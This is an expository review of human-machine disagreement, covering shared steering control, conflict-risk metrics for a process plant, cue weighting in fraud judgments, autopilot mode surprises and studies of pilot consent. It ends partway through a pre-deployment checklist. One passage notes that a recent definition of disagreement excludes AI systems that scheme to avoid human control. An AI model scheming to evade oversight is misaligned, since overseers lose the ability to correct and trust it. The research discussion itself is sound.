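# Human-machine disagreement in decision-making: how small misreadings grow into lasting conflict, and how to prevent it

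## What human-machine disagreement is and when it becomes conflict

Human-machine disagreement is a difference between a person and an automated system in what they observe, how they interpret it, or what they do or recommend. It arises wherever the two share a decision, including in cockpits, control rooms, hospitals and benefit offices, and more recently in work with chat assistants and coding agents. For example, a driver using lane-keeping assistance moves left to leave room for a cyclist. The system, which follows the centre of the lane, turns the wheel back to the right. The driver corrects it, the wheel pulls again, and the driver grips harder.

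Most such episodes end within seconds. The car passes the cyclist, the driver returns to the centre, and the pull stops. A disagreement becomes a conflict when it continues across several decisions while each side acts against or discounts the other. This doesn't imply hostility in the machine. A lane-keeping system only follows a rule that turns distance from a target line into torque. The time over which a conflict develops depends on the work. Steering corrections follow one another in a second or two, while successive rulings on a benefit claim can take months.

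Escalation is growth in the size, frequency or cost of a disagreement that the two sides' responses to each other bring about. If the wheel pulls harder because the bend tightens, the growth has an outside cause and does not count. If it pulls harder because the driver resisted, it does. Steering contains both halves of such a loop. On the human side, *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, cites work by Pick and Cole in which drivers' arms grew stiffer both when they opposed a steady torque and when they tensed their muscles. On the machine side, the response to resistance is a design choice, and Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, built it both ways in a driving simulator. Their system computed a guidance torque

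T = K × (0.19 × sideways error + 3.8 × heading error)

from the car's expected distance from a target path 0.3 seconds ahead and its expected heading error 0.7 seconds ahead. K sets the strength. In one version K fell from 1 towards 0 as the driver's grip tightened, so the wheel yielded. In the other K rose from 0 towards 1, so a driver who tensed up to resist met a stronger push. A ceiling of 5 newton-metres limited how far the push could grow.

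Measured grip did not differ significantly between the two versions, but this is weak evidence that the loop is harmless, because the loop was unlikely to form in this experiment. The ten drivers used only about 8 per cent of their maximum grip, which puts K near 0.92 in the yielding version and near 0.08 in the "stiffening" one. Drivers with the stiffening wheel therefore had almost nothing to resist, and the target path was the lane change that the researchers had asked them to make. Cars were closer to the lane centre after the first lane change with the yielding version (0.28 metres off, against 0.41), but some of that advantage may come from its stronger guidance.

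A misreading is one side's wrong inference about the other's state, output, instruction or goal. In the cyclist case, the steering rule treats a deliberate move as drift, and the driver may mistake the resulting pull for a mechanical fault. Misreading and disagreement often occur together, but either can occur alone. Two parties who understand each other may still want different things. A driver who wrongly believes that the assistance is on may hold the same line it would have held, so no disagreement arises until the first bend.

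Mode and authority determine whether the driver can end the struggle. A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input. For example, a lane-keeping system applies torque when the car drifts towards the line if it is active, but not if it is on standby. An override is a person's rejection or reversal of a machine's action or recommendation. Authority is the right and the practical ability to decide which side's action takes effect, and a driver may have the right but lack the strength. UNECE, the United Nations commission behind many international vehicle rules, addresses this by capping the effort needed to override emergency steering functions at 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. Authority can also vary within one task. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish authority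 over gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means letting a system's output determine what happens. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a nurse may distrust a dosing recommendation but follow it because the ward is short of staff. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, so a driver's trust in a lane-keeping system should be high on a motorway with freshly painted lines and low where snow hides them.

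### Observation, interpretation and action

The driver and the lane-keeping system may observe different things. The driver sees the cyclist, but a camera that detects only lane markings gives the steering rule no information about the cyclist. The markings may also be missing, and European Union lawmakers decided that emergency lane-keeping systems need not operate on unmarked roads because existing technology depends on detecting the lines. The same problem occurs in process plants. Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023) simulated an oil-and-gas separator in *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*. The operator reads the oil level from a gauge on the tank, and the controller receives it from a pressure transmitter. If the transmitter is faulty, the operator and the controller have different oil levels before either makes a judgment.

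In a disagreement about interpretation, the human and the machine have the same data but interpret it differently. For example, a driver begins to change lanes while the steering assistance still follows the old lane. Both have the car's position right, but the assistance treats the sideways movement as an error. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) proposes a controller for this situation. It uses the car's sideways speed and the torque applied by the driver and the system to estimate whether the two are cooperating. It weakens the assistance when their goals differ, and can switch the target to the new lane.

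When a person and a machine disagree at the level of action, they agree about the situation but differ over what to do. For example, both detect a bend in the road, but the driver cuts the corner while the system keeps to the centre of the lane.

When a human and a machine observe a situation differently, they often act differently too. Wen (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, traces the Boeing 737 MAX crashes from a faulty sensor to opposed control actions. Different observations can also lead to the same action. For example, an operator who reads 52 centimetres and a controller that receives 50 may both leave the valve alone. Matching actions are therefore weak evidence of matching observations, and an unnoticed difference may lead to different actions at the next decision.

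Differences in goals don't fit neatly into this scheme. The position paper *Addressing Passenger-Vehicle Conflicts* (Stampf and Rukzio, 2023) describes passengers who want a fast, exciting ride from a vehicle designed for safe and efficient travel. The passenger and the vehicle can observe and interpret the road in the same way and still differ about speed. This difference appears at the level of action, but better sensors or clearer displays will not remove it. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the response should depend on the kind of disagreement: uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may need negotiation.

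### Why some disagreement is worth having

A second judgement can improve a decision only where it differs from the first. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program each sort 1,000 scans into normal and abnormal, and each gets 900 right. If they err on the same 100 scans, they never disagree, and consulting the program changes nothing. If they never err on the same scan, they disagree about 200, and all the doctor's mistakes are among those 200. A clinic that settled every disagreement correctly would get all 1,000 scans right. If it settled 80 per cent of them correctly, it would get 960 right. Always siding with the doctor would give 900, and tossing a coin would give the same on average.

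When there are only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each disagreement. Let h be the share of disagreements in which the person is right, and q the share that the pair settles correctly. The pair does better than the person alone only if q exceeds h, and better than the machine alone only if q exceeds 1 − h. More disagreements give the pair more to gain, but only if q is high enough. The sensible aim is therefore to settle disagreements correctly, and reducing their number is at best a by-product.

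Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016), in *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, reach a similar position for shared control. Conflict is undesirable when the human is right, because it is a nuisance and worsens performance, but desirable when the machine is right, because it warns the operator or properly overrules them. However, a driver who feels the wheel pulling often cannot tell which case applies.

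A low disagreement rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Overrides may fall because the machine has improved or because people have stopped checking it. In a simulator experiment with 18 participants, *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow guidance of fixed strength. Judged only by resistance at the wheel, this would have looked like better cooperation. It did the drivers no evident harm, and they finished the manoeuvre somewhat sooner, but the same habit would be dangerous if the guidance followed the wrong line. To tell improvement from inattention, an organisation has to examine some of the cases in which person and machine agreed, because errors that nobody contested don't appear in a count of overrides.

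The argument that people benefit from machines that disagree with them is stronger than the direct evidence for it. Matthews and colleagues note that in human teams, conflict about the task can help if the members manage it constructively, while personal conflict usually does damage. Stampf and Rukzio ask whether vehicles and their passengers could benefit in a similar way, but do not answer the question. Matthews and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives some reason for caution, in which a simulated robot contradicted participants in most of the scenes they assessed for threats. The researchers expected that dialogue with the robot, or hearing its "inner speech", would increase trust and compromise, but both made matters worse. After seeing this result, they suspected that talk had made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate. However, less compromise is a loss only in scenes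 where the robot was right.

### How the definition changed

Researchers define "conflict" differently, and an investigator who adopts one definition will overlook whatever it excludes. Wen recounts an early definition from computer science, given by Castelfranchi in 2000, under which agents are in conflict when they hold contradictory goals, know that the goals are contradictory, and have to choose. A lane-keeping system does not know that its goal contradicts the driver's, so the struggle over the wheel would not qualify.

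Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink removed that obstacle by defining conflict in terms of control inputs. In their definition, as Matthews and colleagues quote it, conflict lasts as long as the person's control input is inconsistent with the machine's expected input. Their framework lists five possible sources of conflict: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and the implementation of the action. This approach suits a steering wheel or a surgical robot much better than a risk score, because a caseworker who reads the score and ignores it makes no control input to compare. Matthews and colleagues also object that a focus on control inputs may miss disagreements that stem from the machine's autonomy in forming intentions and making decisions, as well as the personal friction familiar from human teams.

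In a 2022 article that became part of the thesis, Wen and his co-workers widened the definition of conflict to a difference in how participants observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. Under this definition, an operator and a controller that disagree about the oil level are in conflict before either touches a valve. The three levels used today, observation, interpretation and action, come from this article. The definition sets no minimum duration, so a momentary difference can count as much as a standing dispute. Its variables describe the process, and none represents what each side infers about the other. Wen and colleagues also assess interpretation from the human side, because they hold that people currently grasp new situations better than AI does. Their demonstration used a simple controller in place of the operator, so it shows that the calculation runs but provides little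 evidence of how operators interpret situations.

*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict state as a sustained misalignment that prevents close cooperation. In the paper's simulation, a model of a human and an automated controller jointly steer a point, with equal weight, towards goals 0.6 units apart. If neither goal moves, then under the published settings the point comes to rest about a quarter of a unit from the human's goal, with both sides still pushing in opposite directions. This conflict persists but does not escalate. When the controller shifts its goal towards the human's, the two sides gradually stop pushing against each other. This remedy requires the controller to know the human's goal, and it improves the outcome only if that goal is the better one.

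The newest definition, which Matthews and colleagues described in July 2026, focuses on argument rather than control. In "reasonable disagreements" between people and AI, both sides have justifications for their analyses, the task requires teamwork, and the two sides must communicate about the dispute to settle it. For instance, an analyst and an AI system might give different weight to spelling mistakes when judging whether an email is fraudulent. Three years earlier, Wen had listed communication as running one way, from human to machine. That description is obsolete now that systems explain and defend their conclusions in ordinary language.

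The trade-off is that the new definition covers fewer cases. Its proponents call their theory preliminary and explicitly exclude contests over physical space and AI systems that scheme to avoid human control. The word "reasonable" also rules out disputes in which one side has no justification for its position, such as those that begin with a failed sensor or a mode the user did not notice. The dispute between the driver and the lane-keeping system barely qualifies, because neither can offer the other a justification.

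### The order of work

People who run such systems tend to choose a remedy early, such as another warning, a longer explanation or a stronger right to override. It is better to choose last, because each remedy helps with some disagreements and is useless or harmful in others. The first step is to find the earliest level at which the person and the machine differ. If the camera has lost the lane markings, explaining the steering rule to the driver will not help the camera find them. The second step is to look for misreadings on both sides, including what the driver takes the steering pull to mean and how the steering rule classifies the driver's resistance. The third is to estimate whether the two responses will reinforce each other or die out, because a pull that ends once the car has passed the cyclist may need no remedy. If the dispute is likely to last or grow, the options are to change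 who has authority, redesign the alerts, improve the explanations or provide a way to appeal.

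## Locating the point where person and machine diverge

When an operator and a controller push a valve in opposite directions, the dispute becomes visible at the valve, but it may have begun at a gauge. To find out where it began, take a single decision and compare the two sides in the order in which information passes through them:

1. Compare what each side observed at that moment, using the raw readings or inputs.
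2. If the observations match, compare what each side took them to mean, including what it expected to happen next.
3. If the interpretations match as well, compare what each side did or recommended.
4. If only the actions differ, compare what each side was trying to achieve.

The investigator stops at the first difference, because any later ones may follow from it. Swapping the inputs tests whether they do. The investigator shows the operator the reading that the controller received and asks what she would do with it, then runs the controller's rule on the operator's reading. If each now does what the other did, the difference in observation explains the whole dispute. Otherwise, there is another difference further down the list.

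After the first difference is repaired, the search should start again from the beginning, because other problems may remain. In the oil-and-gas separator that Wen and colleagues simulated, a sensor fault begins at 1,501 seconds and an error in the controller's logic at 2,001. At about 2,500 seconds the simulated operator finds and repairs the sensor fault, but the oil level keeps swinging because of the logic error. The operator misjudges the situation and begins to react five times as strongly to the same readings. An investigator who stopped after the sensor repair would have missed both the logic error and the operator's misjudgment.

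Expectations are part of interpretation. Wen and colleagues draw on Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, comprehends it and then projects how it will develop. A person and a machine may agree that a tank is filling but disagree about whether the inflow will soon drop. Records of earlier surges can help settle that disagreement. Interpretations can also differ after a hidden transition, because the same reading then triggers a different response.

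A language model may be able to report a piece of evidence and still give it little weight, which makes it hard to separate observation from interpretation. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measures the two separately in 500 constructed scenarios, first by asking a model directly to identify a cue, then by changing only that cue and recording how far the model's final judgment moves. Across 13 models, the ability to identify a cue did not imply that the cue had a matching influence on the judgment. *Represented but misread* (2026) places a similar gap inside the model, between the step where a text's cues enter its internal representation and the step that turns that representation into an answer. If an assistant recommends paying an invoice dated after the contract expired, a user can ask it for both dates, then change only the invoice date to one before the expiry and see whether the recommendation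 changes. If the assistant gives the right dates but its recommendation never changes, it isn't using them.

### When the goals differ

A difference in action alone does not prove a difference in goals, because two people who want the same oil level may choose different valves. But if both sides accept the same forecast for each option and still prefer different options, their goals differ. Suppose an operator wants the tank low before tomorrow's maintenance, while the controller holds it at half a metre. Both have an accurate reading of the current level and correctly predict what each valve setting would do, so a better sensor would not resolve the disagreement.

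Sometimes the machine's goal has been set wrongly. Wen recounts an attack on an American water plant in which a hacker changed the level of sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. A controller given that target would try to reach it even if its sensors were accurate, so someone would have to compare the target with the intended one to find the error. When both goals are intended, there may be no error to find. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that merging their positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. The investigator should therefore record both goals and pass the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

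### The separator, step by step

People often overlook human-AI conflict because faults mask it, according to *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023). A maintenance log, for example, may record a bad sensor but not the ten minutes the operator spent fighting the controller. To make such conflict visible, Wen and colleagues define three variables, which measure the differences between machine and person in observation, interpretation and control action. Each is the machine's value minus the person's, and all three are zero when there is no noise or error on either side.

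Suppose the set point is 0.50 metres and the level normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. The operator's gauge shows 0.50 and the controller's sensor gives 0.56. The observation difference is 0.06 metres, six times the standard deviation, so the procedure stops at its first step. The controller will reduce the inflow and the operator will see no reason to touch the valve, and both responses make sense given their readings. The next job is to check both instruments, preferably against a third measurement, because the comparison cannot show which one is wrong.

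For observation differences, the method in Wen's thesis sets the limit at one standard deviation, here 0.01 metres. Beyond it, the probability of conflict is

P = (F(d) − 0.841) / 0.159

where d is the size of the difference and F(d) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. Severity is S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10), and risk is P × S. For a difference of 0.06 metres, P is almost exactly 1, S is about 0.85, and so the risk is about 0.85. It would reach 0.5 at a difference of roughly 0.036 metres.

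The limit of one standard deviation is very strict. If differences follow a normal distribution with this spread, as Wen assumes, about 32 per cent of readings would exceed the limit with nothing wrong. Wen concedes that it may be too strict but values the early warning. In one simulated fault, the two readings differ by more than the limit at 2,030 seconds, half a minute before the controller raises its alarm. The figure of 0.01 metres is a measure of how much the oil level moves. Both instruments follow the same oil, so this figure is a poor guide to how far apart their readings usually are. A plant could keep most of the early warning with fewer false alarms by logging both readings during normal operation and setting the limit from the differences it finds.

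The same simulation shows what can happen when people work at the wrong step. In two of its three faults, the operator fixes the sensor, by flushing out sand in one case and resetting the transmitter in the other, and the readings agree again. In the remaining fault, starting at 2,060 seconds, the controller closes the valve while the operator opens it, until the valve breaks at 2,500 seconds. The tank overflows 20 seconds later. Wen chose these scenarios in advance to illustrate the framework, so they are not evidence of how often such conflicts end in a spill.

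### From probabilities to a risk figure

Interpretations such as "the sensor is blocked" and "the level is rising" are harder to compare because one can't be subtracted from the other, so Wen and colleagues compare their probabilities. They fit a triangular distribution to the range of possible readings, which gives each reading a probability, and do the same for the interpretations that might follow from a reading. They multiply the two probabilities to get the machine's probability for each interpretation. For the person, they assign a probability to the most likely interpretation and zero to all the others.

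The distance between the two lists is their cross-entropy, a measure that machine learning uses to score predictions. The published figures fit the formula

d = −(1/n) × Σ p(k) × ln q(k)

where n is the number of interpretations, and p(k) and q(k) are the machine's and the person's probabilities for interpretation k. Take two interpretations, "normal" and "too high". If the machine gives them 0.1 and 0.9 and the operator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is about 1.04. If both give 0.9 and 0.1, it is still about 0.16. Cross-entropy falls to zero only when both sides are certain of the same thing, so two sides that share the same doubt appear to be some distance apart. Subtracting the machine's own uncertainty, which turns the measure into what statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence, would correct this.

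Wen and colleagues turn distance into probability by dividing it by the largest possible distance and passing the result through a curve with two adjustable parameters. With the values they assume, the curve amounts to taking the twentieth root. In their worked example, the logic error begins at 2,001 seconds. The distance at that moment is 0.000023 against a maximum of 0.36, a ratio of 0.000064, whose twentieth root is 0.62. They multiply this probability by a severity of 2.46 to get a risk of 1.52. The method raises an alarm because any risk of 0.5 or more calls for action.

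That alarm depends heavily on the choice of parameters. The twentieth root of one millionth is about 0.5, so a distance of one millionth of the maximum counts as a 50 per cent chance of conflict. The severity formula reaches 1 at the same distance, which puts the risk at 0.5. The whole chain from distance to probability to severity to risk is therefore equivalent to raising an alarm whenever the distance exceeds about a millionth of its maximum. If the probability were the ratio itself, with no root, the same logic error would produce a risk close to zero. Neither the parameters nor the threshold comes from data on accidents or on operators' judgments.

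The maximum cross-entropy seems to depend on the software. If one side is certain of an interpretation that the other rules out, cross-entropy is mathematically infinite. The published maximum for a single interpretation is 36.04, the result of replacing zero with the rounding step of standard computer arithmetic, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The severity formula also ignores consequences, since it is based on the size of the disagreement. A six-centimetre disagreement would score the same in a half-full tank as in one filled almost to the rim. To rank disputes by danger, an engineer would have to estimate separately what each side's action would do to the plant.

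The simulation gives mixed results as a test of the method. The risk stays below 0.5 while the only problems are small measurement errors, rises sharply with the sensor fault, and rises further when the logic error is added. It therefore separates ordinary noise from the deliberate faults, but it does not separate the steps from one another. The "interpretation" risk jumps at 1,501 seconds, when the sensor is wrong but the controller's logic is still sound. Checking the difference variables in order is a better way to find where a dispute began.

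A proportional controller represents the operator, adjusting the valve in proportion to the distance from the set point. A change in the strength of that adjustment from 0.2 to 1 represents a misunderstanding, whereas a real operator might remember that the transmitter clogged last week, suspect the repair crew or wait for a colleague.

Using the human side as the reference can also mislead. An interpretation conflict exists if the operator is confused or surprised, but not if the operator is satisfied that the AI is right. A correct but unexpected action by the machine would therefore count as a conflict, which at least prompts someone to look. If the operator wrongly trusts a faulty machine, no conflict would be recorded. To catch such errors, a plant needs checks against an independent measurement, even when the operator and controller agree.

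### The same evidence, weighed differently

A fraud analyst and a program may look at the same email and reach opposite verdicts even when both have accurate information. The Brunswik lens model, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, can be used to examine such cases. It treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, observable signs of something the judge cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* gives the model's usual form as two equations that use the same cues, one for the truth and one for the judgment, each with its own weights and an error term. With an equation for each additional judge, the model can be used to compare a person with a machine. Matthews and colleagues describe a study that did this for aircraft collision warnings, with one human judge and two artificial ones.

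Suppose the analyst and the program judge the email by two cues, a forged sender address and language errors, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. The analyst weights the forged address 0.7 and the errors 0.3, while the program uses the reverse weights. Both call an email fraudulent if the weighted sum of its cue scores is above 0.5.

| Forged address | Language errors | Analyst's score | Program's score |
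|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst's score minus the program's is 0.4 times the difference between the two cues. The two scores are equal when both cues are present or both are absent, but the analyst and the program reach opposite verdicts when only one cue is present.

Now suppose that careless fraudsters tend to forge addresses and misspell words in the same emails, so that only 50 emails in 1,000 show one sign without the other. The analyst and the program agree on 95 per cent of the emails, and their manager concludes that they judge emails the same way. Then the fraudsters start writing their messages with a chatbot. The spelling errors disappear but the forged addresses remain, and 300 emails in 1,000 now show only one sign. Agreement drops to 70 per cent, although neither the analyst nor the program has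 changed, because their earlier agreement depended on the two signs appearing in the same emails.

A manager who sees the disputes multiply may find no recent fault in the program and no decline in the analyst's attention. Old records may not help either. If the two cues always appeared together, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5 and 0.5 would all have produced identical scores, so no analysis of those records could show which weights were used. The investigator has to find or construct emails in which one cue appears without the other, and have both the analyst and the program judge them.

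Asking the analyst to state her weights is quicker but less reliable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier studies that compared the weights people reported with weights estimated from their repeated judgments. People had real but partial insight into their own weights. The two sets of weights can also differ because the person judges inconsistently, or because the investigator measured different cues from those the person had in mind. For example, if the analyst is responding to an odd request for payment, no pair of weights for addresses and spelling will describe her judgments well.

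A cue's weight may also depend on its source. In a threat-assessment experiment by Matthews and colleagues, participants were trained in how strongly each sign indicated a threat. They then combined signs they could see themselves with signs that a human or AI partner reported from sensors. Participants used the information fairly rationally overall, but they gave some signs, including aggression, less weight when the partner reported them. An investigator using the lens model can detect this only by treating "aggression that I saw" and "aggression that my partner reported" as separate cues.

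Not every difference in judgment is a difference in weights. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research in which people became less consistent as the number of cues grew, while language models were often more consistent in labelling tasks. The standard lens model equation, which *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* uses to compare human judges with statistical models of them, separates the two causes. Applied to a person and a machine, its main part is

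agreement = G × R(person) × R(machine)

where agreement is the correlation between their scores. G is the correlation between the scores that their estimated weights would produce, and each R measures how consistently that side applies its own weights. This holds if the leftover errors on the two sides are unrelated.

If the two cues in the email example vary equally and independently, the scores of two perfectly consistent judges with opposite weights have a correlation of 0.72. Two judges with identical weights also have a correlation of 0.72 if one has a consistency of 0.8 and the other 0.9. The first pair disagree about how much each cue matters, so feedback about the weights may help them. It wouldn't help the second pair, whose scores differ only because they apply the same weights inconsistently. To tell which problem is present, the investigator can include some emails in the test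 twice, far enough apart that the analyst won't remember them. If her two scores for the same email differ as much as her scores differ from the program's, she and the program may not disagree about the weights.

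## Finding what people will misread in the machine

Comparing a person and a machine step by step shows where an existing dispute began. But designers can find many misreadings before anyone uses the system, because people tend to misread machines at predictable points. A typical one is when the machine changes what it is doing without giving the user a clear sign.

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline flying to describe how such surprises develop. A gap opens between what the crew thinks the autopilot will do and what it is going to do, either because a pilot has entered something wrong or because the autopilot has changed mode by itself. Crews usually notice the gap from the aircraft's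 odd behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when three things coincide: the system acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, the crew only partly understands its rules, and the display gives weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do next.

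A machine that changes mode by itself can mislead a whole team. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe a July 2011 test flight of an experimental drone whose planned route led to waypoint alpha and then to waypoint beta. When it began to rain, a safety pilot took manual control and happened to fly over alpha. The software registered the waypoint and moved on to the next leg, but the operators' procedure did not advance, because it counted waypoints only during automatic flight. After the rain, the pilot switched the autopilot back on, and the drone set off for beta. The operators expected it to head for alpha, thought it had failed and began to panic. None of the dozen or so other team members present interpreted its behaviour correctly.

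A system may also ignore or cancel a command. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that most fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces, have features that prevent excessive speed or stress. A pilot who doesn't know that such a limit has taken effect will look for another reason why the aircraft isn't responding.

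In other cases the command works but has a side effect. The pilot of an MD-88 airliner set a target altitude, which armed the function that levels the aircraft off. Near that altitude the autopilot switched to its levelling-off mode, as designed. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled that mode, and the aircraft climbed past the target. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although the function had armed.

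Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active, and it can make a sensible entry dangerous. Olson recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to set a descent path of about three degrees, which at 140 knots means losing about 740 feet a minute. In the active mode, the entry commanded a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

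### Following two tokens

*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) presents a way to find such points on paper. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which stand for conditions, and transitions, which stand for events. A token in a place shows that its condition holds. A transition can occur, or "fire", only if every place leading into it contains a token, and firing moves the tokens to the places that follow.

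In this method, one token represents the autopilot's state and another the pilot's knowledge of that state. Both start in the same state, such as level flight. If the pilot commands a climb, both tokens move to "climb", because the pilot knows about the command and the autopilot has received it. A hidden transition moves only the autopilot's token.

In their main example, the researchers designed an autopilot that starts climbing at 1,000 feet a minute if the aircraft is level or descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, since climbing slows it down. If the aircraft reaches that limit just after the pilot has commanded level flight, the autopilot's token moves to "climb" while the pilot's stays in "level". The net also contains an ordinary transition from level flight to a climb, made with the pilot's knowledge, which needs both tokens in "level". The autopilot's token has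 left "level", so this transition is now dead, the Petri net term for a transition that can no longer fire.

A real pilot could still turn the altitude knob. The dead transition only marks the point where pilot and autopilot no longer share a starting state. Pizziol and colleagues look for dead transitions because an analyst can find them from the diagram's structure, but nobody could list every mistaken belief a pilot might hold. The diagram also covers the other two kinds of trouble. When the autopilot cancels a command, both tokens move to the new state, then a hidden transition moves only the autopilot's token back. With a side effect, one command moves both tokens for the setting the pilot meant to change, but only the autopilot's token for some other setting.

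The method depends on a judgment about what pilots will notice. The main flight display showed the new vertical speed in red during the near-overspeed climb, so the change was not strictly hidden, but Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would miss it. If they had assumed that pilots would notice it, both tokens would have moved and the diagram would have shown no problem. A Petri net can therefore show where a missed signal would matter, but researchers have to test users to find out whether they miss it. Pizziol and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not find every conflict.

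### Ten pilots in a simulator

Pizziol and colleagues built the three suspect transitions in the new autopilot's diagram into a 15-minute simulated flight. Their ten volunteers were general aviation pilots with 55 to 12,000 flying hours. The researchers told the pilots to expect abnormal situations, taught them the autopilot's rules until they could recite them, and trained them for an hour. During the training, each pilot had to explain and recover from the near-overspeed climb, an automatic disconnection and a contradictory altitude setting.

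| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met it | Reacted as if aware of it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of staying level | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unwanted climb came just after take-off. Air traffic control told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above them. The minimum separation was 500 feet, which left 100 feet to spare, or six seconds of climbing at 1,000 feet a minute. One pilot had slowed down in advance and never met the problem. Eight of the other nine climbed too far. All eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the extra height, although the researchers had counted one pilot's reaction during the flight as noticing. They had been busy entering one autopilot instruction after another.

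The autopilot disconnected at 10,700 feet, when a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed on the way to 11,000. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm because the cockpit could not sound both at once. All ten pilots noticed the disconnection anyway, since they were watching the altimeter as they approached the target altitude. Three still missed it by more than 500 feet. Half the pilots took 18 seconds or longer to make their first useful move, although they only had to press the autopilot button. Two of the three who failed had acted within nine seconds, so noticing early did not ensure a correct response.

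The unexpected level-off resulted from two rules acting together. The aircraft was descending when it came close to its maximum speed, so one rule required a climb. But the target altitude lay below the aircraft, and another rule made the autopilot level off whenever the target conflicted with the vertical speed. Pizziol and colleagues report that all the pilots noticed something odd, although their coding of reactions during the flight shows that only eight of the nine did. Only one said he had understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed. They had practised with both rules earlier, but apparently not with the combination.

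The experiment shows that trained people who expect trouble can miss a mode change within minutes of explaining it, but ten pilots are too few to establish how often this would happen. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 52 to almost 100 per cent for eight failures in nine, and from 7 to 65 per cent for three in ten. Differences between the three situations are also hard to explain, because every pilot met them in the same order and they differed in workload, alarms and phase of flight. The researchers examined only changes that their diagram had flagged, so the experiment can't show that unflagged changes are safer. Airline pilots, who have more experience with automation, might have done better.

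### Why approval is not enough

In their earlier paper, Pizziol and colleagues propose two remedies for a hidden transition. Designers can remove it, so that the change happens only when both sides agree, or make the machine announce it. Requiring users' agreement looks safer, because they may miss or misunderstand an announcement.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well agreement works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each containing a different conflict. They responded to instructions from air traffic control and could refuse or interrupt the automation's proposed actions. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) explains the two types of conflict behind this design. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation, such as an order to descend to an altitude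 above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the proposed actions go ahead. They did worst with implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson plausibly attributes this to how pilots of highly automated aircraft monitor their instruments. They tend to check particular instruments for an expected change rather than scan them all. This helps them notice when an expected action is missing, but is much less useful for noticing an action nobody asked for.

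When a pilot enters a new landing runway in a 757's flight management computer, which stores the route, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old restrictions useless. But if air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply. A pilot who checks that the new runway is in the computer will find it and has no particular reason to check whether the restrictions are still there.

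Time pressure made the pilots worse at detecting conflicts. The effect of display design is less clear. The 1999 paper lists text and graphic displays among the conditions compared, and Olson reports that nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because similar-looking numbers cluttered the page. But in summarising what appears to be the same experiment, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) lists the type of conflict, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation as the factors that worsened detection, and does not include the choice between text and graphics. Distrust of the automation evidently did not make these pilots better at checking it, which is a reason not to rely on sceptical users.

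Automatically loading instructions into the autopilot also left pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice that an order to "descend" would take them up. When the aircraft climbed, some responded late or tried to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty. An approval step therefore protects users only from effects they can see or predict. An approval screen should list everything that will change, including anything the machine will delete.

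### A check before deployment

A team can use these findings to check a system before putting it into service:

1. List every change that the machine can make without a command, and what triggers it. Add the commands that it can refuse or cancel, and any settings that a command alters besides the one the user meant.
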